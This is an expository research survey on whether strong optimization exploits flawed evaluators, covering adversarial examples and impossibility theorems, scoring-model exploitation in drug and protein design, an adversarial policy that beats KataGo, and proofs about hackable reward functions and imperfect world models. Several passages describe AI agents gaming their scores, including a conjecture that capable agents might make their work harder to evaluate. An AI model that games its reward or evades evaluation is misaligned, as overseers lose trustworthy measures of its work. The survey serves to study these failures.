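Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the class. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and someone can alter a faint pattern without visibly changing the photograph.

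Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, picked another class at random, say cat, altered the photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the result looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

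The new network could hardly have learned this from anything visible, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that real cats also have. In a stricter version of the experiment, every dog was labelled "cat", every cat was given the label of one other class, and so on. A network that learned from the visible animals would then do worse than chance on the test, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

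If the flaws are leftover errors, a more accurate evaluator should have fewer of them, but if they come from useful patterns, training for accuracy on ordinary photographs reinforces the patterns that make the evaluator exploitable, and the developer has to penalize them deliberately. The second explanation also accounts for images that fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns.

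Both views may be partly right. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that others have constructed adversarial examples without such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these examples separately, as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are outside the kind of training that produced them.

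A newer account traces adversarial examples to how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from evidence that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so interference stays small. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that a crafted input can activate combinations that never occur in natural data. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this to the work of Ilyas and colleagues, saying that training against adversarial examples makes a network drop the fragile patterns, which leaves fewer features to overlap. Elimadi still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open problem.

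### Searches that nobody meant as attacks

Chemists use search to design drugs. A program proposes molecules, a model trained on laboratory results predicts which will be active against a disease target, and the program develops the high scorers further. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, asked whether such searches exploit the scoring model. For each of three datasets, they split the data in half and trained three models of the same type. The search optimized the first model's score. The second model was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third was trained on the other half. As the search went on, the first model's score kept rising, while the other two models' scores leveled off much lower and sometimes fell.

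Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first model. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, dispute this. They set aside some ordinary molecules before training and found that the models disagreed about them even without any search. In one dataset, the molecules that the first model scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the third. The gap that appeared during the search was no larger than this disagreement would predict. The datasets were also small, with 40 to 140 active molecules each.

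They then set up two tasks in which the models agreed beforehand, and started the search from molecules like those in the training data. The gap almost disappeared. This suggests that much of the original result was regressional Goodhart, in which a noisy score ordinarily overrates the winners, and that the search had not found a special weakness. But some of the molecules the search designed were still useless as drugs, including long chains with sulfur-sulfur bonds. All three models could rate such molecules highly because none measured whether a molecule was stable or a chemist could make it.

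Recent reviews still treat the problem as unsolved. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* lists exploitation of the scoring function among the main risks of generative drug design. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* adds that a flawed score does limited harm when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, but more harm when it guides the search.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported a clearer case in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then used evolution to train a player entirely inside the imitation, scoring it by how many time steps it survived. In one version, the player survived about 2,090 steps in the imitation, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only about 190 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. It had learned to move in ways that stopped the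 simulated monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imitation more random, so that no trick worked reliably. With a suitable amount of randomness, a player trained in the imitation survived about 920 steps in it and about 1,090 in the real game. Too much randomness made the imitation too hard to learn from.

Protein design has had more mixed results. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into and give a confidence score for the prediction. Designers can use such a program to search for new proteins by repeatedly mutating a random chain and mostly keeping mutations that raise the score. Anishchenko and colleagues did this with an earlier predictor in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021). They made 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria, and 27 appeared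 to fold as predicted. They determined the detailed structures of three, which all closely matched the predictions.

The same approach worked badly with AlphaFold at first. Dauparas and colleagues, who introduced the design program ProteinMPNN in 2022, reported that bacteria given such designs produced a median of only 9 milligrams of soluble protein per liter of culture. When they kept the predicted shapes but had ProteinMPNN choose new amino acids, the median rose to 247 milligrams. So the shapes were mostly achievable, and the search had found amino acid chains that AlphaFold wrongly rated as good ways to make them.

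Later systems combine strong search with outside checks. BindCraft (Pacesa et al., 2025) follows AlphaFold's gradient to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. It then redesigns part of each protein with a version of ProteinMPNN and filters the results using further predictions and physical calculations. Between 10% and 100% of the designs the researchers tested worked, depending on the target.

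### The trained opponent that beat KataGo

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to play against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The second program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo played at superhuman strength, but it lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo rated its position as safe until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo-based programs without computer help.

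This is weaker evidence about blind search than the fireball game is, because the second program's goal was to defeat KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict replies while planning its moves. But the case shows that an evaluator can be superhuman on ordinary positions and badly wrong on others. KataGo had learned from millions of games against itself without correcting the mistake.

Several of the same researchers tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already made, added ring positions to its training. The second trained KataGo and its attacker against each other in turn over repeated rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of network. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks. But when the researchers held each program fixed and trained a new opponent against it, the opponents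 won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively.

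## Proofs that classifiers must have adversarial examples, and their limits

Most defenses for image classifiers, much like KataGo's, soon failed against new attacks. In 2018 several groups of researchers asked whether any defense could work. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, every possible classifier has adversarial examples close to most inputs. These theorems provide weaker support than they seem to for the first premise of the argument about strong search, that the evaluator has flaws.

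### A theorem about points on a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave one of the simplest proofs in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* They treat each input as a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and they measure distance along the surface. A classifier divides the surface into regions, one for each class. Take a class c whose region covers at most half of the sphere, and draw a random input from that class. Then with probability at least

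1 − V_c √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

the classifier either gets the input wrong or gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it. Here V_c (no relation to the true value V) is the class's density at its densest point, divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the sphere.

The proof has four steps:

1. The part of the sphere that the classifier does not label c covers at least half of the surface. Expand it by adding every point within ε of it.
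2. By a result called the isoperimetric inequality, no set that covers at least half of a sphere grows less under this expansion than an exact half sphere does. The shape of the classifier's regions therefore doesn't matter.
3. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a half sphere takes in almost everything when it expands a little. The share left over is at most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
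4. The only safe inputs are in that leftover part, and the class can have at most V_c times that share of its probability there.

Suppose n − 1 = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and V_c = 2. The exponential is then exp(−5), or about 0.0067, which leaves 0.42% of the surface and at most 0.84% of the class. So at least 99.2% of the class's inputs are either errors or within 0.1 of a different label. A distance of 0.1 is short, because two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.57 apart. With n − 1 = 100, the guarantee falls to 24%.

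The guarantee also depends heavily on V_c. In the 1,000-dimensional case, it disappears once V_c exceeds about 237, and a class can easily be concentrated enough to exceed that. For example, a class spread evenly over all points within 60 degrees of a single point would have a V_c above 10^60.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for cubes. If a class is at most twice as dense as uniform anywhere, more than 99.9% of its inputs are either misclassified or within a straight-line distance of 1 of an input that gets a different label, however many pixels there are. Turning one black pixel white is a change of that size. The result is much weaker if the limit is on how much each pixel may change. At 8/255 of a pixel's range, a common limit in experiments, the simple form of the bound guarantees nothing.

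More pixels do not by themselves make robustness harder. Shafahi and colleagues proved that when handwritten digits are enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, the change needed to defeat every classifier grows in proportion to the images. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 input values. The photographs were far easier to attack, which they attribute partly to photographs being more varied and so less tightly packed. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data and on which changes count as small.

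### Other routes to the same conclusion

Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem about concentric spheres that assumes the classifier already makes some errors. In 500 dimensions, a classifier that gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong has an error within about 0.10 of a typical point. Reducing the error rate to one in ten billion raises that distance only to about 0.28. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and the errors they could measure were about as far from typical points as the theorem allows.

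This theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one is easy to write for this task by measuring the input's distance from the center. But training does not necessarily preserve such a solution. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with every coefficient correct, then trained it as usual. Its average loss (the quantity that training reduces) kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples.

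*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to any data with concentration of measure, which means that every set containing at least half of the probability lies close to almost all of the rest. If a classifier's errors contain 1% of the probability, the points far from them can't make up more than half, because then almost everything, including errors, would be close to those points. So at least half of the data is close to an error, and applying the property to that half shows that nearly every input is. For example, if an input consists of n independent features, changing on the order of √n of them is enough to reach an error.

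Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns d normally distributed random numbers into an image. Smooth means that a change in the numbers alters the image by at most L times as much. If no class covers more than half of the images, then over 80% of images are within a distance of 2L of another image that the generator can produce and the classifier labels differently. With L = 1 and images scaled to a typical size of √d, that distance is 20% of an image's size when d = 100, and 2% when d = 10,000. The theorem extends to pairs of accurate classifiers, where a single change to an image can alter the labels both classifiers give it.

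For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that at least a quarter of images must be vulnerable to changes of 10% of their size. The most robust network they tested was vulnerable to changes of 0.2%. Their theorem therefore allows for classifiers 50 times as robust as that network, and it cannot explain why the existing ones were so fragile.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) shows that, for any fixed input to an untrained convolutional network with random weights, a small change that flips the sign of the output very probably exists. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, and how small the change can be depends on how many numbers describe each position. With 10,002 numbers per position, one version of the theorem gives at least a 97.8% chance that a change of at most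 12% of the input's size is enough. An ordinary color photograph has only three numbers per position, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for photographs. Still, the result suggests that this kind of sensitivity need not come from training.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The theorems do not all use the same definition of an adversarial example. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) compare two common definitions in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Under the first, the classifier's label for the altered input differs from the correct label of the *original* input. Under the second, it differs from the correct label of the altered input.

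The two definitions agree as long as small changes to an input never change the right answer. When they do, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples under the first definition. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the right answer, so under that definition a classifier that is always right has an adversarial example next to every input.

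Shafahi et al. use the first definition, and Fawzi et al. require only that the classifier's own label changes. Both theorems also hold for a perfect classifier, because its labels have to change wherever the true class changes. So neither theorem proves that an evaluator has exploits. Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. do count real errors, but they assume that the classifier makes some and prove only that most inputs are close to an error. None of the four theorems establishes the first premise.

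In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derives limits on robustness that hold even for a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs. If an allowed change can turn typical members of one class into typical members of another, no classifier can give the altered members their original label and also label the second class correctly. This again uses the first definition, and the altered input may really belong to its new class.

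A small example from Gourdeau and colleagues comes closer to proving that flaws must exist. Suppose the first two bits of every input agree, and the correct label is either always the first bit or always the second. A learner can't tell which rule is correct, no matter how much of this data it has. If one of the two bits is flipped, the rules give opposite labels, so any classifier must be wrong under one of them. For any classifier the learner produces, there is therefore at least one rule under which at least half of the inputs are a single bit away from a real error. AlexNet's training photographs may have posed a similar problem if peacock-colored pixels and actual peacocks nearly always appeared together in them.

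### Robust classifiers that training cannot find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They construct a task for which the obstacle is computation.

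In their task, two classes of points in a high-dimensional space differ along a few hidden directions. An algorithm can quickly learn a simple linear rule that separates the classes, but that rule is not robust even to small changes in the points. A robust rule also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. Finding it is hard because, apart from the hidden directions, both classes look almost exactly like the same random noise. A learner that works by estimating averages over the data, as gradient descent and most other training methods do, needs a number of estimates that grows exponentially with the dimension.

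Gourdeau and colleagues later gave a simpler proof that robust learning can be computationally infeasible, assuming only that some ordinary learning problems are infeasible. Both proofs use artificial tasks, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs is like those tasks. The proofs do show that an evaluator can have flaws that training cannot feasibly remove, even though a robust evaluator exists. They show that finding the robust classifier is hard for the developer, but not that attacking the fragile one is easy.

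### Tightly packed data

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reply to the impossibility theorems. They find that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into a tiny part of the input space. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure works against robustness. In their survey *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) use the word in the older sense and say that highly concentrated data make robustness impossible.

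Pal and colleagues scale inputs in n dimensions to have length at most 1. Suppose that, for all but a share δ of inputs, a classifier correctly labels the input and everything within ε of it. Then at least one class has all but δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is less than one part in 10^43. The reasoning is similar to that of Shafahi and colleagues. The robust inputs are what remains of a region after removing everything near its edge, and in many dimensions almost all of the volume is near the edge.

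Packing alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be packed into the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, which requires each class to have nearly all of its probability in its own small set and almost none within 2ε of any other class's set. A robust classifier then exists. It labels everything within ε of a class's set as that class, with small corrections where those regions overlap. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are probably packed this way, since people cope well with small changes to photographs.

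They illustrate the point with two classes on the sphere. Class 1 lies entirely within 0.1 of a point P, and its distance from P is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shells of equal thickness around P hold equal shares of class 1's probability, but the shells get smaller toward P, so the density of class 1 is infinite at P. V_c is then infinite too, which makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound vacuous.

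Pal and colleagues put the classifier's boundary at 0.1 from P. That classifier is never wrong, but many points of class 1 are close to the boundary. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 makes the classifier far more robust. In 1,001 dimensions, nearly all of class 2 is more than 0.9 from P, so for almost every input of either class, no change smaller than 0.4 alters the label. Under the earlier theorem, a class with V_c = 2 would be at least 99.2% vulnerable to changes of 0.1.

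This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that V_c is not too large. It is also compatible with the finding of Bubeck and colleagues, because it does not give a general method for finding the robust classifier.

### Measurements on real images

Whether the theorems apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed, which researchers can only estimate from samples. Gilmer and colleagues tried this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network got 0.7% of digits wrong, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, so the arrangement of the digits did not force the errors to be that close.

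Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a more general method. They searched for a set of images that contains a given share of the data and grows as little as possible when one adds every image within the allowed change. If a classifier's errors formed that set, the share of images it failed on under attack would be the size of the enlarged set. They compared the sets they found with the errors of networks trained to resist attack:

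| Images and largest change per pixel | Trained network, errors before and under attack | Constructed set, before and after enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 of the range | 1.2%, 10.7% | 1.35%, 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 of the range | 12.7%, 53.0% | 14.2%, 29.2% |

On MNIST, the network was close to the best the method found possible for a classifier with that many errors. On CIFAR-10, the geometry of the data explained just over half of the failures.

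Later work widened the gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues had estimated that a classifier with an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10 could stay correct under attack on about 82% of images. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) raised the estimate to above 93% by searching among simpler sets. They concluded that concentration of measure is not the main reason image classifiers are vulnerable.

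That conclusion seems right for small changes to these photographs, but the estimates may overstate what classifiers can achieve. A classifier's errors could all fall within a slow-growing set of images, but nobody has trained a classifier whose errors do. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the search for such sets ignores how the images are labelled, so it does not give a realistic limit.

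### What carries over to other evaluators

A fixed evaluator whose score always equals the true value has no exploits, so the theorems do not show that every fixed evaluator has them.

The sphere theorem also covers the wrong kind of mistake for many evaluators. If an evaluator accepts less than half of all possible inputs, the theorem applies to the accepted class and implies that most good candidates are close to rejected ones. Even if those rejections are mistakes, these mistakes give scores that are too low, like the altered stop sign's, so they are not exploits. A similar point applies to classifiers that can answer "don't know". Shafahi and colleagues mention these as a possible escape from their theorem, but object that an attacker could still push good images into that category. This is a serious problem for a car reading road signs, but much less so for a search that needs only one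 good candidate.

Robustness to small changes does not rule out exploits either. In the sphere example, the classifier with its boundary at 0.5 misclassifies every point at a distance of 0.1 to 0.5 from P, since these points belong to class 2. They make up less than one part in 10^300 of that class, so no test on random inputs would include one. But a search that started from a random point and moved toward P until the label changed would stop on one of them. Widening the boundary protects typical inputs against small changes but creates exploits for a search that can go anywhere.

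All of these theorems are about labels, so they also leave open the second premise, that flawed candidates outscore every good one. Theorems about reward functions address scores more directly.

The theorems support the third premise, that the search can reach the flaws, only in special cases. Most of them prove that a nearby adversarial point exists but don't show how long it takes to find, and Shafahi and colleagues list the difficulty of the search as another way classifiers might escape adversarial examples. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) does give attacks whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's size, provided that the error rate is not negligible. According to Daniely, earlier researchers also proved that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example in random networks without convolution. For trained networks, the evidence that search finds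 flaws with little computation comes from experiments such as those on AlexNet and OpenCLIP.

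## Proofs about imperfect reward functions and world models

An evaluator can also score a whole course of action, such as everything a cleaning robot does in an hour. In reinforcement learning, the candidates are *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy's *expected reward* is the total it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The score U is a policy's expected reward under the *proxy*, the reward function that the designer wrote or trained. The true value V is its expected reward under the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants.

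### When a reward function is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

U(π) < U(π′) and V(π) > V(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are *unhackable*.

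Their main example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. Any increase in the proxy score adds at least 1 point of true value, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so the true value can't fall. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth twice as much.

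A proxy that ignores differences between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (truly worth 3). Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can safely leave out.

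### How the answer depends on the available policies

Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable. A *trivial* proxy gives every available policy the same score, which makes it useless. An *equivalent* proxy ranks the policies exactly as the true reward function does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any others exist.

They proved that no other unhackable proxies exist if the available policies contain an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by small enough changes in the action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open set. For finite sets of policies, they proved that other unhackable proxies exist, under conditions that later needed a correction.

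Three policies are enough to show the difference. Suppose a robot makes a single choice:

| Policy | Score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the bedroom | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the proxy is unhackable, because it correctly ranks cleaning the kitchen first and only fails to distinguish the other two. It becomes hackable if the robot can also choose among them at random, with any probabilities. Cleaning the kitchen 10% of the time and otherwise doing nothing has a score of 0.1 and a true value of 0.3. The proxy ranks this policy above always cleaning the bedroom, which has a score of 0 but a true value of 2.

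The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum. The weights, called *visit counts*, measure how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in the visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other, and an open set contains policies that produce this change. A finite set may not contain such policies. With a finite set, one can start with the true reward function and alter it gradually until two policies tie for the first time. No ranking has reversed at that point, so the altered function is unhackable, but the tie means it is not equivalent to the true one.

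*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose the three policies clean the kitchen with probability 0, ½ and 1, and otherwise do nothing. Every reward function then scores the middle policy exactly halfway between the other two, so if any two tie, all three do. Any proxy that isn't trivial must therefore rank them in the true order or in exactly the reverse order. The correction is minor, since few realistic sets of policies have visit counts that all lie on one line.

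Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that their result for open sets also holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the best, however small. In the example, cleaning the kitchen 95% of the time and otherwise doing nothing scores 0.95 and is worth 2.85. Cleaning the kitchen 94% of the time and the bedroom otherwise scores lower, at 0.94, but is worth more, at 2.94.

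### Planning with an imperfect world model

Some agents choose actions by searching inside a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of each action. Even with a perfect reward function, errors in these predictions create a gap between U, the expected reward inside the model, and V, the expected reward in the real environment. The player in the imitation video game exploited such a gap when it survived by stopping the simulated monsters from firing.

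*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The main theorem matches the one for rewards. If the set of available policies contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the real environment.

The earlier proof does not apply here because expected reward does not change additively with the predictions. One wrong prediction affects which situations come later, and therefore how much each later prediction matters. The new proof compares how U and V respond to small changes in the action probabilities. If their gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step raises U and lowers V. If their gradients point in the same direction throughout an open set, U and V must rank all policies alike, because expected reward is a ratio of polynomials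 in the action probabilities and its behavior in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

The guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart for world models. One can alter a reward function freely, and even reverse its sign, but a world model's predictions have to remain probabilities, so altering them gradually may never make two policies tie. The paper gives an example with two rooms, which one can picture as each having a red and a blue button. Pressing red in the first room or blue in the second earns a point. The agent is equally likely to start in either room and has three policies: always press the button that earns a point, always press the other button, or always press red. No matter how the buttons move the agent between rooms, the first policy earns a point at every step, the second never does, and the third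 falls in between.

Every world model therefore ranks these three policies correctly, so a guarantee about non-equivalent models has nothing to apply to here. No model, however inaccurate, could lead a planner to choose the wrong one, which is more reassuring than the paper's description of exploitation as persisting in finite sets. It remains an open question which finite sets allow a model that is neither equivalent nor exploitable.

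A limit on the size of the errors is more useful in practice. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next situations is off by at most δ. Let h be the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks. (If each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, then h = 1/(1 − γ).) U and V then differ by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

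for any policy. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, B is about 0.83 out of a possible 10 points. U and V cannot then rank two policies in opposite orders with gaps of more than 0.83 in both. It also follows that the policy with the highest U is at most 2B, or about 1.7 points, worse than the best policy. With a horizon of 100 steps, B is almost 50 out of a possible 100 points, so the limit on the planner's loss is nearly worthless. A model that is safe for short plans can therefore be unsafe for long ones, even though its predictions are equally accurate at each step.

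### Qualities that an evaluator does not measure

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic theory about employees whose pay depends on only some of their tasks. In the paper's model, work has N separate qualities, such as accuracy and readability, and the evaluator measures only K of them. The agent divides a limited effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each.

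They assume that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximizing a mixture of the evaluator's rewards and the designer's real aims. The evaluator's share, λ, is strictly between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't have to calculate this mixture or want to maximize it, so the model could also describe the products of a blind search if their behavior fits the formula.

Their first proposition is that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose, which makes the work less valuable than it could be. (The proof requires the ideal division to put some effort into every quality, a condition the proposition leaves out.) For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator measures only one but gives it the correct weight, and λ is ½. The ideal division is 50% each, but the agent puts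 80% of its effort into the measured quality, so the true value is about 5% below the ideal.

This is a mild failure, and more effort does not make it worse. Wang and Huang treat a more capable agent as one with more effort to spend, and in the proved part of their model, such an agent always produces more valuable work. Agents in the model also cannot actively harm a quality; they can only neglect it.

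Wang and Huang argue that K must be less than N because no finite evaluation can capture everything, and they count a single overall score as one measurement. But the proof requires that some qualities have no effect on the reward. A single score can depend on every quality in the right proportions, in which case the agent's effort would not be distorted. Real evaluators probably miss some qualities entirely, but that does not follow from their being finite.

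The second proposition is about agents that use tools. If most pairs of tools can interact, the number of qualities to check grows with the square of the number of tools. With one quality per tool and one per pair, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 100 tools have 5,050. An evaluator that measures five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the qualities for 10 tools and 10% for 100. Coverage therefore falls toward zero, as the proposition states, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

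It also concludes that the distortion keeps growing, which the first proposition does not establish. If distortion means lost value, the square-root example contradicts that conclusion. With many equally important qualities, the loss peaks at about 6% when the evaluator measures a third of them. The loss then shrinks toward zero as the evaluator measures a smaller share, because it influences less of the agent's effort.

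Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that the true value of its work could then fall as it became more capable. They compare this to Bostrom's treacherous turn, though the agent's goals would stay the same and only its resources would grow. The conjectures also assume that evaluators never cover more as agents improve. Even with that assumption the proof is incomplete, so Wang and Huang have not proved that stronger optimization makes results worse.

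### From one bad pair to a bad outcome

Hackability means only that U and V rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. It does not imply that maximizing the score leads to the worse policy, or that the loss is large. In the kitchen example, the proxy is hackable once the robot can randomize, but cleaning the kitchen every time is still both the highest-scoring policy and the best one. An unlimited search would find that policy, though a search that stopped early might return a slightly worse policy than it could have.

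Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition of hackability also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change instead. That policy would have a low score and enormous value, but a search for policies that produce clean dishes is very unlikely to find it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is stronger than what their theorems prove.

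Maximization can return a bad output only if that output scores at least as high as the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies this kind of scoring error as the familiar cause of reward hacking. Even such an error may do no harm, because another good output could outscore both. The paper also describes a milder problem, in which the policy stalls near a bad output with a middling score on the way to a better one, slowing training.

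The errors that matter to a search may also be few. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a flawed proxy and ask people or a simulated judge to compare its results with a reference policy's. They then correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeat. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this matched or outperformed the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward function from scratch. A repaired proxy would usually still be hackable in the strict sense, since it is unlikely to rank every policy correctly. The method also requires changing the evaluator between searches, so it can't protect someone who has to keep the evaluator fixed.

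*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that failure is likely anyway, because training never achieves its objective exactly and no formal objective fully captures what developers want. It concludes that strong optimization could plausibly make results progressively worse, and that developers need to limit it. But whether results get worse depends on how common extreme errors are and where they fall, and showing that errors exist does not establish either. Maier and colleagues reply that nobody can check this in advance for human preferences, and that errors have many ways to grow. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not prove that failure is the default.

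A proof of serious harm also needs a standard for how bad an outcome is, because an agent can fall short of the best possible result and still do a lot of good. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent's results with two values. The first is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The second is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world of randomly chosen blocks. An outcome is catastrophic to the degree that it falls from the first value toward the second. In their small grid example, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so a result of 3.9 would be halfway to complete catastrophe, while a result of 9 would be an improvement over not deploying the agent, even if 10 were possible.

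*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, makes a stronger case for danger. It considers agents that maximize a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which virtually any such proxy leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The agent needs no hostile aim. A robot acting at random would probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images.

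This result comes much closer than hackability to showing that strong search must go wrong, but it depends on those conditions, including a large gap in value between the present world and one optimized for an unrelated goal. They also note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

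## When strong search does not find exploits

Limiting a search can keep it from finding exploits, but it also misses good candidates that more search would find. Some strong searches return good results without such a limit because the evaluator has few exploitable flaws, the search rarely reaches them, or someone keeps correcting the evaluator.

### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

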